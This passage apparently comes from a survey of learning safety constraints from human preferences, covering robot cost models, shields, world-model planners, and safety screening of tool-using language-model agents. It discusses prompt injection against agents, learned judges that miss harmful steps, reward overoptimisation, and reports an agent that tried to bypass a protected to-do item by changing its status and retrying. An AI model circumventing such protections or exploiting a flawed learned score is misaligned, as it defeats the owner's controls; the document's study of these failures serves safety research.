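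Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone always raises the learned cost of an unsafe run, given the same start and the same number of training steps. They don't prove that the cost rises by the right amount. In the proof's simplified setting, which treats each run separately, the increase is at most $\delta$. If a run just over the limit and a disastrous run have the same learned cost, the safety label also pushes both costs up equally. The dead zone therefore raises the costs of unsafe runs without recovering how much worse one is than another, and the result depends on choosing a suitable $\delta$. On Goal and Push, a width of 1 worked best, 0.1 was too small, and 2 made the robot too cautious.

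The second change is a term that rewards the cost model for spreading its scores:

$$-\zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat C(\tau))}{H(p(\mu))}.$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(\hat C(\tau))$ is the variance of the learned costs in a batch of runs, $H(p(\mu))$ is the entropy of the preference labels, and $\zeta$ is a small weight. If all runs have nearly the same cost, the costs give the policy little information about which actions to avoid. Li and colleagues show that the variance limits how large the policy's gradient can be. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger gradient, but on Goal the term seemed to help. Halfway through training, the cost was 18.4 with it and 24.8 without it. By the end, both versions had a cost of about 18.5, but the version with the term earned more reward, 23.4 against 20.7. A weight ten times larger ruined training and cut the reward to 6.5. This sensitivity isn't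 surprising, because a wider spread always improves the term, and the term has no built-in limit on the spread.

PbCRL trains the cost model in two stages, using 18,000 queries about recorded runs before the policy starts training and another 2,000 about the policy's own runs during training. The second stage mattered on Goal, where stopping after the first gave a true cost of 22.7, which is over the limit.

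During the second stage, the program also adjusts $\delta$, the width of the dead zone. It compares the share of runs that the cost model puts over the limit with the share that the labeller calls unsafe, and changes $\delta$ to make the two shares match. This can correct a model that misplaces the limit, but it would not correct the error in the example of the 100 runs, because the model and the labeller both put exactly ten of them over the limit.

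### How PbCRL did, and who gave the labels

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true cost, and the plain Bradley–Terry cost model, which is Safe RLHF adapted to robots. Each cell gives the reward, then the true cost, both averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619; 4.8 | 2,367; 4.7 | 2,494; 5.6 |
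| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057; 4.9 | 2,659; 4.6 | 2,807; 4.9 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876; 5.0 | 5,247; 4.9 | 5,948; 5.9 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5; 20.7 | 23.4; 18.5 | 24.3; 27.0 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8; 36.2 | 3.2; 34.9 | 4.1; 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0; 38.3 | 8.7; 37.5 | 9.0; 50.8 |

PbCRL kept its average cost under the limit on all six tasks, while the plain model did so only on Walker2d. PbCRL's result on Goal is especially good because it earned almost as much reward as an agent trained with the true cost, though on Push it earned a third less. But when Li and colleagues set a limit of 20 for every task, PbCRL slightly exceeded it on HalfCheetah (20.3) and Push (20.7).

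A simpler remedy would be to keep the plain model and train the policy under a stricter cost limit. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal with limits of 18, 15 and 10. The true cost fell, but the balance between reward and safety was worse than PbCRL's. Someone with only safety labels would also not know how much stricter to make the limit.

In the robot tests, a program, not a person, gave all the labels. It compared runs by their true cost and marked them safe or unsafe by the true limit. The recorded runs for the first stage came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which the owner of a new robot could not train without already having a cost function. Li and colleagues state that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. This is a serious assumption when learning a limit, because the limit's position is determined by the runs closest to it, where people are most likely to disagree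 or change their minds.

Li and colleagues also misdescribe RLSF, whose policies were overly cautious in the comparison, as a Bradley–Terry method. Chirra and colleagues designed it to learn from safety labels, not preference comparisons, so the difference between the methods reflects the kind of label as well as the shape of the learned costs. On Goal, RLSF's average learned cost was still 89.5 at the end of training, far over the limit of 20. A multiplier keeps rising while the learned cost is over the limit, which would explain why the robot gave up so much reward.

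### Making an existing policy safer

A robot may already have a policy that does its job well but carelessly. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adjusts such a policy using only recorded runs, without a cost model or a multiplier. It adapts direct preference optimisation from language models.

That technique needs two answers to the same prompt, and recorded runs rarely contain two different actions in exactly the same state. PREFINE gets the second action from the policy itself. For each state in a safe run, the recorded action counts as preferred to the one the policy would take now. For each state in an unsafe run, the policy's own action counts as preferred. Write $a^+$ for the preferred action, $a^-$ for the other one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original policy. Training then raises

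$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}\right]\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the policy responds. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the original policy gave both actions a probability of 0.2. If the new policy gives them 0.3 and 0.1, the expression is 0.75. A further term rewards the policy for imitating the safe runs. Without it, the policy became safer but soon forgot how to do the task.

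Many of these invented comparisons are wrong, because the policy's own action may be just as safe as the recorded one. Verma and colleagues found that contradictory labels made up about 70% of the comparisons for HalfCheetah early in training and 62% later. For Walker2d, the share fell from 54% to 38%. Drawing the second action from other recorded runs where possible produced even more contradictions.

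The PREFINE paper reports results on 12 simulated tasks, with costs scaled so that anything below 1 meets the limit. On AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot has a speed limit, the cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13 with no loss of reward. PREFINE met the limit on every task except CarCircle, where the cost fell from 4.58 to 1.23. Fine-tuning took about an hour and a half, compared with more than ten hours for two competing methods.

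Verma and colleagues say that the policies kept their expert-level performance, but in their results the scaled reward, averaged over the 12 tasks, fell noticeably, from 0.87 to 0.65. The average cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36. Most policies therefore ended far below the limit and could have gained more reward by accepting more cost. PREFINE uses the limit only to sort the recorded runs, so nothing in training moves the policy's cost back towards the limit when it falls too far below.

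"Preference" is also a loose term here, because a program sorted the runs by their true total cost, then picked 100 safe and 20 unsafe ones for each task. A person could do that sorting, and 120 judgments is a small number, but nobody has shown how well PREFINE works when a person makes mistakes in the labels.

### When one answer covers both the task and safety

Safe RLHF depends on labellers answering two questions separately. Many existing sets of comparisons contain only one answer per pair, from people who wanted different things. One owner likes a fast robot and another a slow one, and both dislike wet floors. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* tries to recover what such people agree on. It writes the reward behind person $z$'s answers as

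$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where the shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe step and 0 for any other.

If the penalty $K$ for an unsafe step is large enough, everyone prefers any safe segment to any unsafe one. In segments of 50 steps, with personal rewards between −1 and 1, the total personal rewards of two segments can differ by at most 100, so a single unsafe step outweighs that difference if $K$ is more than 100. With enough labels, one learned reward for the whole crowd then ranks every safe segment above every unsafe one. This wouldn't hold for people who would accept a wet step in exchange for a much faster crossing.

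Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task also brings in the crowd's personal tastes, and a group's tastes have more influence the larger its share of the labels. In one test, the majority wanted the robot to stand still and supplied ten times as many labels as the others. The learned reward was still higher for safe behaviour, but it was also higher for standing still. With a low weight on the learned reward, the robot did its new task unsafely, and with a high weight, it was safe but did well only on tasks that suited the majority.

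The proposed method infers a code for each person from a set of that person's answers and learns one skill per code, rather than adding rewards. A controller then picks among the skills to earn the new task's reward. Every skill comes from somebody who avoids unsafe steps, so a controller restricted to these skills should avoid those steps too. Switching between skills is less of a problem here than in HaSD's navigation test, because the theory assumes that each skill acts safely in every state, including states where another skill has left the robot. A real skill may act unsafely in some of those states.

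On six simulated tasks, two versions of the method cut the safety cost to 2% and 3% of what a robot trained on the task reward alone incurred. They earned 92% and 93% as much reward as an algorithm that knew the true safety rule. Adding the learned reward with a weight of one half left 5% of the cost and earned 82% of the reward. Comparisons about safety alone gave the best results without the true rule, leaving 1% of the cost and losing no reward on average. These results favor asking about safety separately, as Dai and colleagues did, when the questions can still be chosen.

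Programs generated all the labels in these robot tests, following the assumed split between personal taste and shared safety. Reversing some of the labels at random made the robots less safe but only slightly worse at their tasks, so an owner watching only task performance would not have noticed the problem.

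## Screening plans and actions before they are carried out

A policy that meets its average cost limit may still drive through the puddle on a given run. Scoring the routes that the robot simulates in its world model can catch this before execution, but such a check also needs a rule for acting on the scores.

### Choosing the best plan or refusing the bad ones

The simplest rule is *selection*. The robot carries out whichever candidate $\tau_i$ has the highest total score:

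$$\tau^*=\arg\max_i\hat R(\tau_i).$$

A *veto* instead removes every candidate below a threshold $b$, which leaves the set

$$\mathcal A=\{\tau_i:\hat R(\tau_i)\ge b\}.$$

The robot can then choose from this set by some other standard, such as speed.

Suppose five routes to the door score 4, 3, 1, −2 and −6, and the threshold is 0. Under selection, the robot takes the route that scores 4. Under the veto, it rules out the two routes that score below 0 and takes the quickest of the other three. Now suppose a pipe bursts, and the routes score −1, −3, −4, −6 and −9. Under selection, the robot takes the route that scores −1, because one route always has the highest score. Under the veto, it rules out all five and has to do something else, such as wait or call the owner.

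Selection doesn't need a score with a fixed zero, but a veto does.

Simulating more routes helps only if some of them are acceptable. If each randomly generated route has a 10% chance of being acceptable, there is a 12% chance that 20 routes will all be unacceptable, and almost no chance that 100 will. But if the whole floor is wet, simulating more routes won't help. A larger pool is also more likely to include a route that the model overrates.

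A veto can also do harm. If the robot is already in the middle of the puddle, every route begins with wet steps, so a strict veto rejects them all, including the shortest way out, and the robot stays in the water. Stopping is a good response to a flooded room only while the robot is still on dry floor. Once it has crossed the limit, a sensible check would switch from vetoing routes to selecting the least bad one.

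### Shields and safety critics

A *shield* is a program between the policy and the motors. It lets an action through if the action meets some condition and otherwise substitutes a different action. A person can write the condition by hand, such as a minimum distance from every cable, or a program can learn it.

A *safety critic* is a learned condition. It estimates the total cost that will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on with its policy:

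$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The shield blocks the action if this estimate is above a limit. The critic's estimate includes later steps because an action may be harmless in itself and still make an accident unavoidable. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the puddle and needs a metre to brake. Its next step is dry and carries no penalty, but every action it could take afterwards leads into the water. A shield that checked only single steps would let the robot get this close, whereas one with an accurate critic would have blocked it earlier.

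A preference model needs several additions before it can screen plans. It has to evaluate an action's consequences, so the program must either feed it whole simulated plans or train a critic on its scores. It needs a threshold based on absolute judgments and set for plans about as long as the ones the robot will propose. It should also become more cautious in unfamiliar situations. If three networks score a plan at 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5, the average of 1.0 passes a threshold of 0, but the lowest score does not. Vetoing on the lowest score rejects some good plans, but it guards against errors that all but one of the networks make.

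### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Since a real robot may come to harm while collecting bad examples, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a program invent them. Their method, ReQueST, begins with recorded movements, from which it learns a world model. It then searches for an imaginary trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

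$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a person's answer would be and $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the world model gives to the trajectory. With $\lambda$ at zero, the program can produce images that no person could interpret. With a very large $\lambda$, it produces only ordinary behaviour.

Nobody can calculate the true usefulness of an answer in a problem of this size, so ReQueST uses four substitutes for $J$ and invents one trajectory for each:

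- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees most;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so that the user can correct the model if it is overrating something bad;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled.

The user marks each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe. The networks learn to predict the marks, and the program generates four more trajectories. When the user is satisfied, the robot plans with the world model and carries out the plan with the highest predicted reward.

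Searching for low rewards helps make up for the lack of bad examples when all the questions come from a competent policy. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the finished model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Methods that asked about behaviour in the training environment did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on a car-racing video game, and they used simulated users in all their experiments.

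The labelling is safe, but collecting the recordings used to train the world model may not be. In these experiments the recordings came from policies that acted at random, which is harmless in a video game but dangerous for a robot in a room with cables. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations by experts instead. That would protect the robot, but a world model trained on recordings without wet floors may show the puddle as ordinary floor, and the owner would then label the imaginary crossing as fine.

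### Driving in the learned simulator

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, kept the learned simulator but let a person find the dangerous situations. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. A program learns a world model from recordings of real runs.
2. A person drives in that simulator with the arrow keys, going off the road on purpose some of the time.
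3. The person compares pairs of short segments from those drives and says whether each one is safe. A reward model learns from the answers.
4. The agent goes to work in the real environment, using the world model to simulate random sequences of actions and the reward model to score them. It carries out the first few actions of the best sequence and then plans again.

Asking about safety reveals the reason for a preference, which the researchers call its *justification*. The person first says whether each segment is safe. The program asks which one is better only if both are. The answers determine the label $\mu$, which is the probability of preferring the first segment that the model should learn to predict:

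| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Only the first segment is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 |
| Both are safe and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second segment is safe | 0 |

A preference based on safety therefore gets a label of 1, and any other preference gets a label of 0.75. These labels go into the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient has size $|\hat P-\mu|$, the gap between the prediction and the label. When the model starts at 0.5, the gradient has size 0.5 for a safety preference and 0.25 for any other. The gradient for an ordinary preference reaches zero once the totals differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, because the prediction is then 0.75. At that point the gradient for a safety preference still has size 0.25, and it never reaches zero.

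Kazantzidis and colleagues state a version of this argument as a theorem that such reward models put safety first. The result shows that safety labels have more influence on the fit when the model is uncertain, but not that every safe plan will score above every unsafe one. A long stretch of fast progress could still outweigh a moment on the grass.

#### What the driving experiments found

The tests used the same car-racing game. One person provided all the labels for the main results, and another repeated the work as a check. The evaluation score was 10 points for each new piece of track, minus 1 for each step on the grass or kerb. The agent never saw this score during training.

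For the world model, the researchers recorded 600 drives of 1,000 steps each, mostly careful but with some deliberate mistakes. They suggest that the owner of a real machine could stage such mistakes gently, by letting a vehicle roll into foam barriers or having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. DROPJ then trained without driving on the grass in the real game, whereas a standard algorithm that learned in the real game spent about 50,000 training steps on the grass.

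Letting a person drive saved a lot of computing time. ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate each 50-step trajectory, so its best model required about four hours of waiting, whereas the person drove ten runs of half a minute each. With the same kind of step-by-step labels, the human drives also led to somewhat better scores, although the difference was not quite significant ($p=0.06$), and the cars spent about as much time on the grass with either method.

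Answering 500 comparisons took about 66 minutes with safety questions and 62 minutes without them. The car trained with safety questions slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. This caution lowered its score relative to the car trained on preferences with ties. These tests compared ten drives by the best model of each kind, so they give little indication of how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

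The car trained on the repeat labeller's answers scored 2,086 on average and never touched the grass. Of the 600 pairs that both labellers saw, they gave conflicting answers on 2% of those involving an unsafe segment and 23% of those in which both segments were safe. These percentages exclude 210 pairs that one or both of them skipped, often because the simulator had produced a distorted picture or the case was debatable. The labellers therefore agreed about clear dangers, but the percentages largely exclude the hardest cases near the limit.

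Kazantzidis and colleagues also introduced errors on purpose. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe segments, the car scored a little lower but still kept off the grass. Mistakes about unsafe segments did far more damage. DROPJ withstood an error rate of up to about 10% but broke down above 15%. The difference arises because a mistake about two safe segments can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75, whereas a mistake about an unsafe segment can turn a 1 into a 0.

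The car still drove fairly well when its world model was trained on 25 recorded drives instead of 600, even though the model could barely reproduce a bend. With ten drives, the car could hardly drive at all. Changing the colour of the road or the grass after training made the driving only slightly worse, but changing both made it much worse, probably because the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. An owner should therefore collect new labels after changing the colours of the agent's surroundings, for example by replacing the carpet.

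#### Several dangers at once

In a harder version of the game, the road had potholes and other cars, and each danger had its own weight. If a segment showed more than one danger, the most serious one determined the label. This version took 1,500 comparisons at about nine seconds each, or nearly four hours.

Small differences in the weights changed what the car avoided. In a test with potholes but no other cars, with weights of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit potholes more often. Swapping the two weights had the opposite effect. Slightly lowering the weight for other cars also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions knocked it into them. The weights set the relative importance of the dangers, but not how many potholes are acceptable, so someone has to adjust them by watching the results.

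#### A planner that could refuse but doesn't

DROPJ always carries out the best-scoring candidate sequence, so it cannot veto them all. On very sharp bends, the car sometimes stopped rather than leave the road, but only because one candidate involved hardly moving and scored best. Without such a candidate, the car would have carried out the best-scoring of the others, however bad it was.

DROPJ already collects the information needed for a veto, because the person says whether each segment is safe, but the program uses these answers only to calculate the comparison label. Two unsafe segments get a label of 0.5, the same as two equally good ones, so the label doesn't record that both were unacceptable. An owner could also use the answers as safety labels to set the score's zero point without asking any more questions, although nobody has tested this with DROPJ.

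### Tuning a shield by comparison

A person's judgments can also determine how strict a hand-written shield is. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) did this for a four-legged robot that walks between obstacles.

Their shield uses a *control barrier function*, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe. In simplified form, $h$ is the distance to an obstacle minus the radii of the obstacle and the robot. The shield picks the command closest to the one that the ordinary controller proposed, subject to

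$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, a robot one metre from contact may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. At 0.2 metres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. The permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the gap, so in theory the robot never makes contact.

In practice the cameras don't locate obstacles exactly, and the legs don't follow commands exactly. Three more settings add safety margins for these errors. Engineers can calculate margins that cover the worst case, but in the simulation these made the robot so cautious that it failed to make progress towards its goal. Looser margins let the robot get through, but they don't guarantee safety in the worst case.

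The four settings have about 13,000 possible combinations. The learning method, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, tries three combinations per round. A person watches the results, says which is better, and labels each one safe or unsafe. These are *ordinal labels*, meaning that they place each item in one of several ordered groups, here two. The method assumes that every combination $a$ has a hidden value $r(a)$ to the person and that similar combinations have similar values. The probability that the person prefers one combination to another is a logistic function of the difference in their values. As with the imagined trajectory at the limit, each safety label acts as one more comparison, here with a combination whose value is the safety threshold $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.

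The program keeps an estimate $\hat r(a)$ of each value and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$ for its uncertainty. It considers only combinations for which

$$\hat r(a)+\lambda\,\sigma(a)>\beta.$$

The researchers set $\lambda=-0.5$, so a combination has to clear the threshold by half a standard deviation. A combination with an estimate of 0.3 passes if its uncertainty is 0.4, because $0.3-0.2$ is above zero, but fails if its uncertainty is 0.8, because $0.3-0.4$ is below zero. The program therefore avoids unfamiliar combinations unless their estimates are high. It draws a random guess at the value function that is consistent with the answers so far, and tries the combination in the permitted region with the highest value under that guess.

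In 50 runs on an artificial problem, this restriction reduced the number of unsafe trials and hardly slowed the search for the best settings. Cosner and colleagues then ran 30 rounds on a simulated robot whose measurements of the obstacles were off by ten centimetres. The robot learned to walk between the obstacles, with minor breaches of the safety condition along the way. They then ran seven rounds with a real robot indoors and three on grass outdoors, continuing in each place until the user was satisfied. The simulated and real robots completed 120 trials in total, 30 of them on the real one.

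The method makes unsafe trials less likely but does not rule them out. The researchers accept this because the shield keeps working whichever settings the program tries, so a bad choice should bring the robot too close to an obstacle rather than cause a disaster. An error in the learned preferences makes the shield looser or tighter but cannot remove it. The hardware tests showed that one user could reach satisfactory behaviour, but they did not include a comparison with an engineer tuning the same settings by hand.

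### Comparing complete runs of a language model

A language model that can use software tools also produces trajectories. It reads a request, calls a tool to open a file or send a payment, reads the result and calls another tool. An attacker may try to take control of the model by hiding an instruction in a web page or an email, which is called *prompt injection*. A bad trajectory from such a model often consists of steps that would each look reasonable alone.

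In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained such agents to plan, check the plan for danger if necessary, and then either act or refuse. They wanted to reward early refusal. If only the outcome is scored, an agent that follows a malicious instruction but backs out just before typing in a password could get the same score as one that refused at once, because the outcome may be the same.

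The MOSAIC method has the agent attempt each task four times. Instead of a human labeller, another language model compares every pair of runs and chooses the safer and more appropriate one. Each run earns a point for every win and half a point for every tie. If the agent refuses immediately in one run, stops halfway in another and carries out the harmful request in the other two, the rewards are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent also earns points for correct formatting and loses some for long-winded answers.

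On a benchmark of harmful requests, this training raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 74% to 87% and halved its harm score from 0.18 to 0.09. When the judge scored each run alone instead of comparing pairs, the trained model refused only 79% of requests and had a harm score of 0.14. This supports comparing pairs. However, the reported measures cover how often agents refused and how much harm they did, not how early in a run they refused, so the evidence for earlier refusal is indirect.

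The effects also varied between models. Training cut Phi-4's refusals of harmless requests from 43% to 19%, but it also cut refusals of harmful ones from 94% to 88%. Comparisons among four attempts are relative, so they can correct an agent that refuses too often or too rarely. As with selection, the weakness is that the least harmful attempt gets the top reward even if all four are harmful.

In MOSAIC, the agent learns to write out safety checks, but it decides when to do so and does not have to pass one before acting. On the benchmark of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 wrote out a check on 72% of its turns and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 0.1%.

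### A language model as the selector

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice when the agent acts, without changing the agent's training. It addresses agents that do more harm the harder they pursue a goal. For instance, an agent that keeps rewriting a post to attract attention tends to make it more toxic.

Before the task begins, the agent's own model lists safety constraints, such as leaving protected files alone. At each step it proposes five candidate actions, then combines some of the better ones and rewrites some of the worse ones. GPT-4o receives all the candidates, old and new, and picks the one that best balances safety and usefulness. In a check, its choices matched human annotators' answers 92.5% of the time.

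It is unclear what happens when every candidate is bad. Wan and colleagues write that the system rejects them all and halts, which would be a veto. But under the instructions they print for choosing among posts, GPT-4o may not answer "None" or pick an apology. An agent that followed those instructions would publish the least toxic post even if all of them were toxic.

Pairwise comparison is used afterwards, to measure success. GPT-4 read one run by the protected agent and one by an unprotected agent, then chose the safer. With GPT-4 as the agent, the protected version scored 0.70. This shows an improvement, but the run judged safer could still have been unsafe. A separate count of unsafe behaviour gives a better idea of how safe the agent was, but the published figures conflict. The main results put the rate at 6.99%, down from 22.22% without protection, while the comparison of the method's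 parts gives 0.69% for the same model and method. Closely related language models also chose the actions and graded the runs, so the grader could easily miss the same dangers as the agent.

### How well models rank runs

Both methods depend on a language model's ability to tell a good run from a bad one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability called Plan-RewardBench, which contains 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs. In each pair, both runs attempt the same task with the same tools, and one is better. Many of the worse runs closely resemble good ones but contain an outdated constraint or an invented tool result.

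Language models also supplied the reference answers. A panel of three models scored each run, further checks removed unclear cases, and two people independently judged 291 of the pairs. The two people agreed well with each other, especially on safety, which suggests that the questions have definite answers. However, the published agreement figures don't measure how well people agreed with the panel.

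The best judge overall, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% over the benchmark's seven categories, where guessing would get 50%. The judges differed much more on pairs that tested whether an agent refused a dangerous request properly. GPT-5 got 85% of these right and Qwen-Plus 56%. Reward models that give each run a separate score, the closest equivalent of the preference models in robotics, got between 49% and 59%. This category has only 51 pairs, so GPT-5's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 75% to 95%. The gap between GPT-5 and the reward models is too large for chance to explain easily.

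The judges' accuracy was fairly steady for short runs but dropped sharply for very long ones, where several judges did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell most steeply for judges that read two runs side by side, probably because they had twice as much to read. The judges also made systematic errors that matter for screening. They often overlooked a dangerous final step if it followed a series of helpful ones. They also tended to prefer an agent that said it lacked the tools for a harmful request over one that refused on principle, though the first agent might comply as soon as it got the tools.

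Screening a single action is also harder than choosing the safer of two runs, because there is no second action to compare it with. Suppose a check blocks 85% of harmful actions and 15% of harmless ones, and one action in 100 is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, it blocks 85 harmful ones and 1,485 harmless ones, and misses 15 harmful ones. About 95% of the actions it blocks are harmless, and an owner who has to review them will soon stop reading carefully.

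### Limits that no score can lift

Results like these support an objection to the whole approach. According to this objection, an agent that must never delete certain files should not have permission to delete them, and nobody should rely on a model to notice when the agent tries. The operating system, the bank or the door lock can enforce such a limit without understanding what the agent is doing, whereas a learned judge relies on text that can mislead it.

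Wan and colleagues asked an unprotected agent to delete every item with "Test" in its title from a simulated to-do list. One item was protected, and when the agent failed to delete it, the agent tried to change the item's status to get round the protection, then kept retrying. The application refused every time, but a learned check that misses 15% of harmful attempts would have an 80% chance of letting through at least one of ten, if its misses were independent.

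MOSAIC training lowered the success rate of direct prompt injections against Qwen2.5 from 55% to 42%. Adding MOSAIC's checks and refusal option to GPT-4o, without training it, lowered the rate from 76% to 21%. Even 21% would be unacceptable for an agent with access to a bank account.

Agarwal and colleagues argue the opposite, that filters outside the agent act too late and do not shape how it plans. They are right that outside limits are blunt. An assistant that answers email must be able to read private messages and send new ones, but those two permissions also let it forward a medical record to the wrong person. A rule against sending anything after reading a private message would prevent this but make the assistant nearly useless. Whether a message is appropriate depends on what it contains and who will receive it. People can judge this by comparison but find it hard to write down. On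 a test of such leaks, MOSAIC training reduced Qwen2.5's leak rate from 32% to 26%, and the model became slightly more helpful.

Permissions and the learned screen can work together if the screen cannot loosen the permissions. The permissions set the range of actions open to the agent, and the screen refuses some of those actions or passes them to a person. An error in the screen can then cause a needless refusal or let through a bad action within the permitted range, but it cannot allow an action outside that range. In the room, the owner could put a low barrier round the puddle and a switch in the bumper that cuts the motors on contact. The preference model would still be needed for the jerky driving and the near misses, which no barrier can prevent.

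## What goes wrong when the agent optimises against the learned model

The owner has to rely on the preference model to prevent jerky driving and near misses, so it makes sense to test the model first. The usual test fits the model to some of the comparisons and counts how many of the remaining answers it predicts. A score of 98% does not show that the model will be reliable during training, because the held-out comparisons only cover behaviour that somebody happened to record, while the robot searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward within the model's limits.

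Suppose 100 unsafe ways of crossing the room earn more reward than any safe one, and the model has a 2% chance of wrongly passing each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it blocks all 100 is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so there is an 87% chance that at least one passes and a perfect optimiser picks an unsafe crossing. Reducing that chance to 5% would require the model's error rate on unsafe crossings to fall to about one in 2,000.

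Real errors are correlated. If all 100 crossings are variants of one short cut, the model may misjudge all of them or none, and the chance of failure is then closer to 2%. But a real robot has far more than 100 options, which raises the chance.

An agent also gains less from exploiting errors in the learned score when the score is a limit rather than a goal. An agent that maximises the score gains from any overrated behaviour, even spinning on the spot, while an agent limited by the score gains only if the behaviour also earns reward, as a short cut does. The experiments below used the learned score as a goal, so they may overstate how often a limit would fail.

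*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result from Fluri and colleagues (2025) that low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimisation. Regret is how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best possible one. For example, suppose true scores run from 0 to 1, and the model is exact except on one behaviour, which has a true score of 0 but which the model scores at 1.1. If that behaviour makes up one in 10,000 of the recordings, the average error is 0.00011. A policy that maximises the model's score still chooses that behaviour, and gets a true score of 0 when it could have got 1. If the behaviour were rarer in the recordings, the average error would be smaller, but the policy would lose just as much.

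### Searching harder with the same score

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured what happens as a simulated robot searches harder. The robot started with a policy cloned from recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner made 256 noisy variants of the policy's next 20 actions, scored each with a learned reward, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. Searching harder shifts the weight from a spread over many variants to almost entirely the top scorers. The planner used the exact simulator, so errors in predicting movement could not affect the results.

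The table gives the total true reward.

| Task | Labels | Cloned policy, no search | Learned score, gentle search | Learned score, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 2,000 from a crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping | 2,000 from a crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 simulated | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer | 300 from one researcher | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
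| Sliding a plate | 500 simulated | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search with the learned score did worse than no search in every row. On hopping, the learned score explains only part of the drop. Search did badly there even with the true reward, because the robot often fell over and planning 20 steps ahead is not enough to foresee a fall.

The model trained on the researcher's labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but gave the worst result, with the arm never opening the drawer in 20 runs of hard search. The researcher had answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs. When a program labelled all 300 by their true reward instead, the arm opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When the program labelled only the other 245, the arm never opened it. Success apparently depended on the order of the closest pairs, which accuracy on the clear ones does not measure. A limit likewise depends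 on the order of pairs close to the threshold.

Held-out accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model scores the planner's own variants. The drawer model with 500 simulated labels predicted 88% of held-out answers, but its scores for the planner's variants had a correlation of 0.07 with their true rewards. The hopping model's scores had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward on the recordings, but 0.66 on the planner's variants. Bakshi and Bose therefore recommend testing a score on the candidates that the planner will choose between.

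Choosing among single actions had a similar weakness. With a model fitted to 500 simulated comparisons, picking the model's top-scoring action from 16 noisy ones earned 530 on the drawer task, compared with 755 for taking one noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing helped at every number of candidates. Simulating more routes before picking one therefore makes a robot safer only if the model is good enough.

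### States that no labeller saw

With the simulated drawer labels, searching hard for a high learned score moved the arm into a corner of the workspace that none of the recordings had visited. The learned score rose while the true reward fell. The labels did not constrain the score in that corner, so the network's output there could take any value, and the search found a place where it was high.

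Collecting 2,000 labels instead of 500 made hard search safe on the drawer task, where it earned a reward of 948, but on the plate task it still earned only 319. Unfamiliar states do not always cause trouble. On a window-opening task, the robot spent most of its time in states outside the recordings, and searching still raised its reward from 295 to more than 375.

On the plate task, the learned score of the executed run fell along with the true reward, so the robot had not found a place that the model overrated. Bakshi and Bose think the robot was choosing plans that scored well only by chance. The planner replans at every step, so it keeps switching from one such plan to another. Collecting labels in new places would do little to fix this.

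### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

A model can also rely on the wrong feature. In the room, a robot that drives carefully is usually slow and stays dry. A model that had learned to reward slowness would rank nearly all the recorded crossings correctly, but would also accept a robot that crawls through the puddle. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this systematically with simulated labels in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Each model below had 52,326 comparisons, far more than most owners could collect.

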